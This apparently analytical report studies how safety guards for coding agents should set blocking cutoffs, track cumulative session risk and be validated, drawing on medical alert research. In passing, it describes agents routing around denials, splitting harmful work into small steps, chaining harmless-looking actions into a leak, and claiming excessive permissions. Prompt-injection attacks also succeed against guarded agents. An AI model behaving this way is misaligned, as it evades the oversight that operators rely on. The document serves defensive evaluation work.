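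These numbers depend on how quickly a particular reviewer tires, which approval rates don't measure. An operator can measure it as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing the reviewer a dangerous command that won't run if approved. Planted commands would also increase the share of alerts that deserve a refusal, which should help if the reviewer has learned to distrust alerts. Until an operator has measurements, it seems best to start with a few alerts a day and add more only if the reviewer keeps catching the planted commands. The limit has to be set per reviewer rather than per agent, since someone who supervises four agents has no more attention than someone who supervises one.

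Several changes would let a guard cover more actions with the same number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest not repeating an alert to the same clinician about the same patient. Similarly, a guard could save the user's answer for one command on one target until the session ends, which is far safer than a permanent rule allowing all Python commands. It could also ask the user to approve a plan once, then check each action against it. People seem to engage with plans, but a plan that says "delete merged branches" doesn't specify which branches the agent will pick.

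Better approval prompts may also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Users could judge a command more easily if the prompt listed the files it would delete and showed whether a backup exists. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files, though they may just be more careful in general.

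### A veto that alerts nobody

Auto mode and Auto-review avoid most alarm fatigue because they ask the user far fewer questions than people can handle. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the user would get one question about every 56 sessions, assuming 59 actions per session, compared with four per session under manual approval.

The remaining questions are harder, though. By the time auto mode prompts the user, the agent is stuck and the user may not have been following its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation erodes the skills overseers need. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation, so the effect on people who supervise coding agents is plausible but unmeasured. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users should have the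 attention to do so because they get so few other questions.

A silent veto can also hide a disagreement about what the agent should be doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that if a user objected to an action's purpose and not just its method, the agent can seem to overreach when it looks for another way after the denial. If a guard blocks an upload because the data should never leave the company, it needs to stop the task or tell someone, because any other route would cause the same harm.

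Someone also has to check the guard's decisions, which is as tedious as responding to alarms. A person who labels a random sample of allowed actions may see one harmful action in several thousand, a lower rate of real problems than almost any hospital alert has. If the auditor finds no harmful actions, the agent may be safe, or the auditor may have stopped paying attention. Adding a few known harmful actions to the sample would show whether the auditor still catches them.

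## Risk that builds up over a long session

When a guard rarely interrupts, an agent can take hundreds of actions before a person looks at its work, and small risks add up. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, as Bengio and colleagues point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* A guard with a 1% cutoff would allow 200 actions at 0.5% each, even though the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

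### When a cutoff for each action is enough

The 63% doesn't by itself show that the cutoff is wrong. Suppose each harmful action costs $200 and each false block costs $2. Allowing all 200 actions loses 200 × 0.5% × $200, or $200 on average. Blocking them all loses 200 × 99.5% × $2, or $398 on average. Allowing them is better, even though at least one will probably do harm. If losses add up, the session's expected loss is the sum of its actions' expected losses, so a cutoff that minimises each action's expected loss also minimises the total.

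This holds even if the risks are linked, although the 63% figure does not. Suppose all 200 actions are safe on a test database and harmful on the live one, and there is a 0.5% chance that the agent has connected to the live one. The chance of any harm is then 0.5%, but the loss would be $40,000 if harm occurred, so the average loss is still $200.

A cutoff for single actions fails if one loss ends everything that would have followed, or if the operator has capped the total risk for a session. It can also fail if harm comes from several steps that look harmless on their own, or if blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

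### When one loss ends the session

In Bengio and colleagues' bandit experiment, an explosion ended the episode. The guard that knew the true probabilities prevented nearly all explosions if its cutoff was low enough. With a 10% cutoff, explosions were frequent, and more accurate probabilities could not have helped.

The remedy is to include in L the value of any work lost because the agent has to stop. Suppose a harmful action does $200 of damage and also ends an overnight run that would have produced another $600 of work. L is then $800, and with false blocks at $2 each, the cutoff is about 0.25%. The cutoff rises towards 1% as the run nears its end, because less work remains to be lost. If harm would instead destroy everything the run has produced so far, the cutoff should fall as the run continues.

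Medical researchers model choices like this with Markov decision processes, which divide time into steps and account for how each choice affects later ones. For example, a patient who turns down a donated liver may get a better one next month, but may also die before then.

### Dividing a session's risk allowance

Suppose an operator decides that at most 1% of sessions may damage a live system. The simplest way to meet this cap is to divide it equally among the actions in a session. If there are 200 actions, each may have a risk of at most 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. This works even if the risks are linked, because the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

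The limit is very strict. In the cost formula, a cutoff of 0.005% implies that a missed harm is about 20,000 times as bad as a false block. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, about one in 3,700 actions appeared to cause damage beyond the code, so an average action would have more than five times the permitted risk. The guard's estimates would also be hard to check at this level. By the rule of three, an operator would need 60,000 labelled actions with no harm among them to show that their risk was below 0.005%.

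Equal shares also waste most of the allowance, because most actions need almost none of it. In this invented session, the total risk is 2.55%:

| Kind of action | Number | Risk of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests and test runs | 150 | 0.001% | 0.15% |
| Edits outside the project folder | 40 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Deletions and deployments | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

A cutoff of 0.005% per action would block 50 of the 200 actions and leave a total risk of 0.15%. A cutoff of 0.1% would block only the ten deletions and deployments and leave 0.55%, which is still within the cap. If the operator knows roughly what a typical session contains, it is better to choose the cutoff based on the session's total risk than to divide the cap by the number of steps.

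The guard can also keep a running total of the estimated risk of the actions it allows, and block any action that would take the total above 1%. If the safer actions in this session came first, the guard could still allow two of the ten deletions and deployments. But if the ten came first, five of them would use up the whole allowance, and the guard would have to block every web request and test run for the rest of the session. A running total therefore works better as a backup to a cutoff than as a replacement for one.

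The total also depends on where a session begins and ends. Restarting an agent resets its total to zero. With a 1% cap per session, a team that runs 100 sessions a day can have about a 63% chance of at least one harm on a given day. If the cap is meant to protect a particular database, the operator should add up the risk to that database across all sessions.

Ray divides the allowance differently, by limiting the share of harmful actions that the guard may miss. To keep the chance of an unsafe session below δ over H steps, the guard has to hold its miss rate to δ/H. For 1% over 200 steps that is 0.005%, and conformal calibration would need 19,999 labelled harmful actions to support it. The target is so low because the proof allows for the possibility that every step is harmful. Ray also gives a formula for independent steps. If a share q of the steps is harmful and the guard misses a share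 β of those, then:

chance of an unsafe session = 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a miss rate of 5% keeps the chance of missing at least one harmful action over 200 steps to about 1%. Achieving that miss rate takes only 19 labelled examples, but the operator has to trust the base rate of 1 in 1,000.

Ray's other option is to calibrate on whole sessions. Each session with harmful actions counts once, using the score of its lowest-scoring harmful action, which the guard is most likely to miss. The calculation then doesn't depend on the number of steps, and a 1% target needs at least 99 labelled sessions. But whole future sessions have to resemble the labelled ones, including in their length and in how the agent reacts to the guard.

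### A limit on each release and a limit on the whole deployment

For their "Scientist AI", Bengio and colleagues limit how much a single release may raise the log-odds of harm. They also set a limit for the whole deployment, based on comparing the chance of harm if the system runs for its full life behind the guardrail with the chance if it never releases anything.

A system can meet the first limit every time and still exceed the second. Suppose each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, which raises a 0.1% chance to 0.101%. If these increases add up over 200 releases, the log-odds rise by 2 and the chance of harm reaches about 0.73%. The guardrail can't detect this build-up from one release, because it compares releasing with withholding from the same starting point, so any risk from earlier releases is on both sides and cancels out.

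The paper's example is a chatbot that makes a user slightly more vulnerable with each of many replies, while each reply passes the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues state that someone has to separately check or assume the limit on the whole deployment. To divide that limit among releases, designers would need to know how the separate increases combine. The paper leaves running totals and limits that change over time to future work.

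### Harm spread over several steps

An agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email may leak them, even though each of these actions is usually safe. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses this example to define "safety drift", in which every action appears safe by itself but the sequence does harm. According to *PASTABench* (2026), existing guards typically judge each action independently, which makes such sequences hard to detect.

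The usual cutoff can still handle the email if the guard has the session's history. The cutoff applies to the probability of harm given everything that has happened so far, which might be 0.05% for a typical email and 5% for one sent just after the agent read a file of passwords. Auto mode's guard doesn't receive tool output, so it would have a record that the agent opened the file, but not that it contained passwords.

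*DreamGuard* keeps a compressed summary of the session and updates it at every step. From this summary it produces one score for the danger of the next action and another for the risk that has built up over the sequence of actions.

History is less useful when no single step does much of the damage. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster). Auto mode flagged this before it ran. If the agent had gone one pod at a time, the guard would have made about 2,000 decisions, each with little at stake.

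A counter can handle some of these cases without estimating a probability. Ray's example is a payments assistant with a daily limit for each recipient. With a limit of $1,000, the guard would allow three transfers of $300 to the same person and block the fourth. Injected text can't change this result, because the rule depends only on the amounts. An agent could still send $900 to each of 50 people, so the operator would need an overall limit too.

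Counters can't enforce every rule about sequences. Ray proves a guard that checks actions before they run can't ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come.

### How a block changes what comes next

When a guard blocks an agent's action, the agent usually proposes another, which may be safer or more dangerous. A tumour, by contrast, doesn't change because a hospital lowers its treatment threshold, although prescribing more antibiotics does change the bacteria that later patients carry.

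Error rates measured without blocking can't be used to predict how an agent will act after a block. Ray imagines two agents that behave identically as long as nothing stops them. After a block, one finishes safely and the other may propose a new harmful action. The guard has the same error rates on both agents' unblocked runs, but keeping the second agent safe takes more blocks.

Ray works out the consequences in a small invented model. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. It has an 80% chance of being harmful if the score is high and a 20% chance if the score is low. If the guard allows the proposal, the session ends. If the guard blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same low score. However, this proposal has a 60% chance of being harmful if the first score was high, and only a 2% chance if the first score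 was low.

Consider a guard that blocks high scores and allows low ones. Going by its error rates on first proposals, harm should get through in 12% of sessions, all from low-scoring first proposals. The true figure is 36%, because the guard also allows the dangerous second proposals. To bring this down to 5%, different guards have to block different numbers of harmless proposals:

| What the guard uses | Harmless proposals blocked per session |
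|---|---|
| Both scores, in order | 0.55 |
| Only the current score and whether this is the second try | 0.86 |
| One fixed cutoff on the score | 1.14 |

The best guard blocks a high-scoring proposal and also blocks the second try, however safe it looks. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how much memory would help with a real agent.

The per-action formula can take account of what follows a block. Let G be the extra loss to expect later in the session if the guard blocks the action instead of allowing it. Ray derives a rule of this form:

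cutoff = (C + G) / (C + L)

With C at $2, L at $200 and G at zero, the cutoff is the usual 1%. If blocked agents tend to try something worse, at an average cost of $4, the cutoff rises to 3%. If a block tends to make the agent ask a question that prevents $1 of later damage, the cutoff falls to 0.5%.

Ray also tested real guards on a small agent in AgentDojo, running 949 tasks with attempted prompt injections under each condition. Without a guard, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict guard reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter guard blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. On the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guard, the strict guard cut the share completed from 26% to 16%.

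Ray then reran the 389 tasks on which attacks had sometimes succeeded, with and without each guard, and compared the results task by task:

| Guard | Attack succeeded only without the guard | Attack succeeded only with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

Ray concludes that blocking sometimes diverted the agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. That is plausible, but the agent's behaviour also varied between identical runs. On the same tasks, 45 attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent in the first run and 38 in the second. Some of the 22 attacks that succeeded only with the lighter guard may reflect this variation. Comparing two unguarded runs task by task would show how many.

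In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found a similar gap between judging single actions and protecting whole sessions. They added hazards to ordinary desktop tasks, such as extra files that a careless agent might overwrite, while leaving a safe way to finish. Their best guard classified 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly. When it supervised an agent through 45 full tasks, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. Feedback may not be the main reason, because the guard was also much less accurate on single actions drawn from these riskier tasks.

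Other guards have done better in full sessions. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on pairs of sessions that were identical up to the risky step, where the agent acted safely in one and unsafely in the other. The guard reduced successful attacks on two benchmarks by 77.3% and lowered the agents' average score for useful work by 2.8 points.

### Limits on repeated denials

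Every retry gives a harmful action another chance to get past the guard. Suppose an agent keeps proposing harmful actions and the guard catches 83% of them, independently each time. The chance that at least one gets through is 43% within three attempts and 98% within 20. Auto mode's fallback to manual approval after three blocks in a row would limit this agent's chance to 43%, which is still much higher than the 17% chance for a single attempt.

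Three blocks in a row are also strong evidence that something is wrong. If a guard wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it will block all three actions in a set of three harmless ones about once in 16 million sets. In practice, false blocks are less random, since a guard that misunderstands a task may reject every version of the same harmless command. Whether the actions are harmful or the guard is mistaken, a person needs to resolve the problem.

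Auto mode's other limit, 20 blocks in a session, is less informative in very long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach it after about 5,000 actions. Codex avoids this by setting its limit at ten denials in the last 50 reviews. It also limits consecutive denials, but any other result resets that count, according to OpenAI's documentation. An agent that made one bad request in every six would never reach either Codex limit.

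The guard can also treat an earlier block as evidence that the next action is more likely to be harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 17% of auto mode's blocks would be correct. If the agent tried something harmful again after half of those correct blocks, about 8.5% of the actions it proposed right after a block would be harmful. That is 85 times the risk the guard would use if it applied the base rate to every action.

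### Recovering after a block

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They don't say who judged the solutions acceptable. If the reviewer did, a workaround that fooled it would count as a success. To discourage workarounds, Codex tells a denied agent not to pursue the same outcome by indirect means, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

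An agent recovers from a block most easily when a narrower version of the action would do the job. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. If that choice is blocked, the agent only has to choose a role with fewer permissions. If the block was a mistake, a Codex user can approve that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

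Stopping can be dangerous, for example when a database is half moved. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, they propose a guard that estimates whether the agent could still avoid disaster after the proposed action if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If not, the guard replaces the proposed action with a recovery action.

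The same test covers some losses that build up. One of their examples is a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above a month's living costs. The guard tracks how far the balance is above that amount and steps in when a purchase would make it impossible to stay above it. Judging each purchase by itself could miss the problem, because every item might be reasonably priced.

In simulated driving and online shopping, these guards prevented disasters more reliably than guards that only blocked actions, without making the agents worse at their tasks. But Pandya and colleagues trained the guards by letting simulated agents crash and go bankrupt many times. An operator could do the same for a coding agent only with a realistic copy of the systems the agent might damage. An operator without one could take the simpler approach of writing down a safe fallback for each risky procedure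 before it starts.

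## Testing the cutoff before relying on it

A guard depends on estimates of base rates, probabilities and the harm from each kind of error, and a mistake in any of them can make it worse than having no guard. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which tests whether a medical prediction model leads to better decisions than treating everyone or treating no one. An operator can use it to compare a guard with blocking every action and with blocking none.

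### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis adds up the good and bad results of a set of decisions in a single figure, the net benefit. For a guard with cutoff t:

net benefit = (correct blocks − false blocks × t / (1 − t)) / actions judged

Because t = C / (C + L), the weight t / (1 − t) equals C / L, where C is the harm from a false block and L is the loss that a correct block averts. At a 1% cutoff, 99 false blocks cancel out one correct block. Blocking nothing has a net benefit of zero at every cutoff, so multiplying a guard's net benefit by L gives the average saving per action compared with having no guard.

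*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure. The analyst picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this over a range of thresholds to draw a curve. The analyst then does the same calculation for treating everyone and compares the two curves.

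Vickers and colleagues give the example of 740 men whose doctors recommended a prostate biopsy after a blood test. Of these men, 192 had cancer. At a 25% threshold, a model based on blood tests, age and a physical examination had a net benefit of 0.117, which is equivalent to finding 11.7 cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Performing a biopsy on every man had a net benefit of about 0.013. At thresholds from about 10% to 90%, the model did better than performing a biopsy on every man or on none. Vickers and colleagues suggest that most men's own thresholds would be between 10% and 40%, so doctors could recommend the model without knowing exactly how each man weighs a missed cancer against a needless biopsy.

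### A decision curve for auto mode

Anthropic's test sets don't give the base rate, so the operator has to supply it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a version of the formula that takes the base rate as a separate input:

net benefit = base rate × catch rate − (1 − base rate) × false-block rate × t / (1 − t)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful. At a 1% cutoff, auto mode's two stages together have a net benefit of 0.001 × 0.83 − 0.999 × 0.004 × 0.0101, or about 0.00079 per action. This table gives the net benefit per 100,000 actions:

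| Cutoff | Cost ratio (L/C) | Both stages | First stage alone | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 83 | 93 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 83 | 85 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 79 | 8 | −909 |
| 5% | 19 | 62 | −354 | −5,158 |
| 20% | 4 | −17 | −2,029 | −24,875 |

At a 1% cutoff, using both stages is as good as stopping 79 of the 100 harmful actions with no false blocks. The first stage alone stops more harm, but its roughly 8,500 false blocks cancel nearly all the gain. Blocking every action is far worse than not blocking at all.

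The first stage alone is better than the full pipeline only when a missed harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.13%. The earlier version of this comparison gave a ratio of about 390 because it assumed twice as many harmful actions. Above a ratio of about 14,000, blocking everything would be better. An operator who thinks the ratio is between 50 and 200 doesn't need a more exact figure, because the full pipeline is the best of these options throughout that range.

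Auto mode's verdicts are the same in every row, and only the weight on false blocks changes. A guard that outputs probabilities would block different actions at each cutoff, so the operator would have to recount its correct and false blocks for each row.

### Comparing precision with the cutoff

With fixed verdicts, there is a shortcut. The net benefit is positive when:

correct blocks / false blocks > t / (1 − t)

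The left side is the odds that a blocked action is harmful, and the right side is the odds at the cutoff. A guard with fixed verdicts is therefore better than no guard exactly when its precision is higher than the cutoff. By similar algebra, it is better than blocking everything exactly when the share of allowed actions that are harmful is lower than the cutoff.

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about 17% of the actions that auto mode blocks are harmful, as are about 0.017% of those it allows. So auto mode is better than either blocking or allowing every action at any cutoff between 0.017% and 17%. The range for its first stage alone is about 0.007% to 1.1%, so that stage is barely worth using by itself at a 1% cutoff. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the upper limit for the full pipeline would fall to about 2%.

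### Why accuracy, AUC and the Brier score can't settle it

The usual measures of a guard's performance favour different options. These figures also assume that 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful:

| Option | Accuracy | AUC | Net benefit per 100,000 actions at a 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 99.9% | 0.50 | 0 |
| First stage alone | 91.5% | 0.92 | 8 |
| Both stages | 99.6% | 0.91 | 79 |
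| Block everything | 0.1% | 0.50 | −909 |

Having no guard scores better on accuracy, because accuracy counts a missed harm and a false block as equally bad, and false blocks are much more common. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, Washton and Toma (2026) tested three models for detecting opioid misuse. The most accurate model classified 86.7% of people correctly but missed 61.5% of those who had misused opioids. Only 11.7% of the sample had done so, so labelling everyone a non-user would have been right 88.3% of the time.

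The AUC is slightly higher for the first stage alone. For a guard that only allows or blocks, the AUC is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless actions allowed. It doesn't depend on the cost ratio or the base rate, so it would still be higher for the first stage if a false block were as bad as a missed harm. The AUC can also conflict with calibration. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models. The model with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated, and neither fact shows which model a doctor should use.

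The Brier score accounts for both ranking and calibration, but it ignores how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If an allow counts as a 0% probability of harm and a block as 100%, the Brier score is the share of wrong verdicts, so it favours having no guard, as accuracy does. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, show that this can lead to a dangerous choice. In their example, 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. The first test catches 50% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients, and the second catches 95% and clears 50%. The first test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41, where lower is better. At a 5% threshold, the second has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Even treating everyone, with a net benefit of 0.158, is better than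 using the first test.

These measures are still useful during development, when the aim is to find out whether a guard's ranking or its calibration is at fault.

### How much 52 examples can establish

The test included only 52 real overeager actions, so auto mode's true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At a 1% cutoff, the net benefit per 100,000 actions would be 87 if the miss rate is 9% and 66 if it is 30%, so the guard would be well worth having in either case.

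The choice between one stage and two is less certain. Both miss rates come from the same 52 actions, and the comparison depends on how many of those the first stage flagged and the second released. There were about five, or 10.4%, but the true share could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%. The first stage alone might therefore become the better choice once a missed harm is 370 times as bad as a false block, or not until it is 1,700 times as bad. This uncertainty doesn't change the choice for an operator whose ratio is about 100, but at a ratio of about 1,000 the test is too small to determine whether one stage or two is better.

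Vickers and colleagues think that confidence intervals should affect the choice when a new model would replace an accepted practice, or when more data can be collected first. The operator with a ratio of 1,000 is in that position. Switching to the first stage alone would mean about 21 times as many false blocks, so it is worth labelling more harmful actions before deciding. On one view they discuss, someone who has to choose now should take the option with the better expected result, whether the chance that it is really better is 51% or 99%.

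The interval accounts only for chance in which actions ended up in the set. Results can also be too favorable if developers used the same set to improve the guard. Anthropic used its set of real overeager actions to tune the first stage's caution and to decide what information the guard should receive, so the published miss rates may be somewhat too low. Vickers and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem, called overfitting. A model built from 20 random numbers per patient, using 500 patients of whom 10% have the disease, will typically have an AUC of about 0.70 on those patients but 0.50, the same as guessing, on new ones.

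They also measured how overfitting affects net benefit. They repeatedly drew samples containing 50 cancers from their prostate data, built a model on each sample and tested it on that same sample. At a 25% threshold, the average net benefit was 0.123, compared with 0.117 in the full data. The results for individual samples varied far more, with nine in ten between 0.090 and 0.159. Overfitting therefore distorted the estimates less than chance variation between samples did, and no correction for overfitting can remove that variation.

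Repeated cross-validation was the best correction overall. It divides the cases into ten parts, then builds the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, until every part has served as the test. A developer with 52 harmful actions could choose a guard's wording in the same way, as long as actions from the same session stay in the same part.

The assumed base rate can matter more than either problem. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, auto mode's net benefit at a 1% cutoff falls from 79 to about 4 per 100,000 actions.

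### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 18% of patients but caught only 33% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight of them to find one case.

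Singh attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. A guard's developers can make a similar mistake by collecting harmful actions only from sessions where a user objected, which excludes harms that users overlook.

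At Michigan, about 12% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the rest, so the alert was better than evaluating everyone or evaluating no one only at thresholds between those figures. If missing a case is more than about 17 times as bad as a needless evaluation, the threshold falls below that range, and it would have been better to evaluate everyone.

Even that overstates the model's benefit, because doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If these were the only patients who could benefit, the useful precision was 2.6%, and the benefit of finding one of them had to outweigh the burden of about 37 other alerts. An operator should likewise count only the harm a guard prevents that the sandbox, the user or the agent's own caution would not have stopped.

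Later tests of the same model gave similar results. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across sites. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits in Houston. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the model caught 14.7% of cases with a precision of 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

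The Houston model correctly gave no alert for 95.3% of patients without sepsis, but a simulated alert that fired at random did the same for 95.5%. A low false-block rate is similarly weak evidence that a guard works, since a guard that blocked 0.4% of all actions at random would have the same rate as auto mode.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems, after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. It performed better than the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. But the cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, and precision at those cutoffs ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could have received far more alerts than it expected,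 or missed many more cases.

The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals, using the cutoff of 25 that Epic recommends for an initial evaluation. The AUC was 0.86 and the precision was 14.5% when the researchers used each patient's highest score. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62 and the precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

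Testing a guard by session could be just as misleading. If an agent uploads private data and the guard blocks only a harmless test run later in the session, a session-level test would count that as a success. Operators should calculate the guard's error rates for individual actions and measure the harm per session separately.

### From stored data to live actions

*Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which developers test a model on their own data, then on data from other places and later periods, and finally measure its effect in use. A similar sequence for a guard would have four stages. The operator should set the stopping rules before seeing any results, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

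| Stage | What to report | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Local data kept out of development | All four outcomes for each class of action; net benefit and its uncertainty at the cutoffs in use | The current arrangement, or no guard, has a higher net benefit |
| Silent running | Blocks per day, precision, added delay, and harm in a random sample of allowed actions | Precision is below the cutoff, or there are far more blocks than the stored data predicted |
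| Limited release | The same figures, plus tasks completed, what agents do after a block, and how many users turn the guard off | A severe harm gets through, a block causes serious damage, or many users turn the guard off |
| Randomised comparison | Losses from harm and from blocks in each group, with their uncertainty | Total losses are higher with the new guard |

The stored data should come from the operator's own agents and from a later period than the data used to develop the guard. If developers change the guard after seeing the results, they need new data to test it again.

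In silent running, the guard flags the live actions it would block but doesn't block them, so the operator's existing protections should stay in place. Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way, without showing clinicians its scores.

At this stage, the operator can quickly establish whether the guard is better than having no guard. For that, the guard's precision only has to exceed the cutoff, so the operator can begin by labelling the actions it would have blocked. If five of the first 30 were harmful, the true precision would probably be between 7% and 34%, well above a 1% cutoff. At auto mode's error rates, and with one harmful action in 1,000, collecting 30 blocks would take about 6,200 actions. Measuring how much harm the guard misses takes a much larger sample.

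Running the guard silently also keeps its verdicts from influencing the labels. Wong and colleagues warn that live sepsis alerts may have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Their definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so the alerts could have raised the model's measured accuracy. Similarly, a developer may be more inclined to label a command harmful after being told that a guard blocked it. After the switch, the hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, which allowed them to compare both models on the same patients. An operator who replaces one guard with another can do the same.

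However, silent running can't show how agents respond to blocks, which sometimes lead them to try something worse. That requires a limited release.

### Meta's relaxed cutoff

Meta has rolled out automatic approval of code changes in stages. Its system, RADAR, reviews changes written by people and by AI, and can put low-risk ones into use without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use.

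RADAR checks changes using fixed rules, a score that predicts whether a change will cause a production incident, and a review by a language model. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can pass the risk score. For AI-written changes made from standard instructions, the limit is the safest 50% if those instructions have a strong safety record and the safest 20% otherwise.

Each set of instructions must first go 60 days without causing an incident, with few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers. Daily caps limit how many changes it can deploy, and a delay gives people time to reject an approved change. Meta can pause any source that causes trouble. An operator could introduce a guard in much the same way, starting with one team and a few kinds of reversible action.

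Meta also relaxed the risk cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the cutoff did not make the system less safe.

The published figures don't establish this. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. In Meta's example for the risk score, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Sorting by score alone would then give the other 90% about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged changes.

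The incident rate also covers all the changes RADAR reviewed, with no separate figures for before and after the cutoff moved. If the newly eligible quarter of changes caused five times as many incidents per change as the safest quarter, and the two groups were equally large, relaxing the cutoff would have tripled the overall rate. That rate could still be one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Meta would have to report the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles to show whether the new cutoff is too loose.

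Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. The cutoff is also a rank, not a probability. If AI tools began to write riskier code overall, the safest half would still pass, even though every change in it might be more dangerous than before.

### Comparing teams at random

A randomised comparison avoids most of these problems, because the groups should differ only by chance and in which guard they have. The operator should randomly assign whole teams to a guard. Randomising single actions would mix the two conditions, since a block changes what the agent does next and team members often share systems.

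If every team is going to get the guard, the operator can introduce it to them in random order, which is called a stepped design. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, which helps separate the guard's effect from changes that affect everyone, such as a new version of the agent.

The number of actions a randomised comparison needs depends on the question. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the guard stops 83% of harmful actions, 20,000 actions in each group would lead to about 20 harms without the guard and three or four with it, a difference large enough to detect. Distinguishing a guard that misses 17% of harmful actions from one that misses 10% would take more than 400,000 actions in each group, and even more if harmful actions cluster in a few sessions. Most operators will therefore have to use labelled cases to choose between similar guards, and save randomised comparisons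 for larger questions, such as whether a guard is better than asking users to approve each action.

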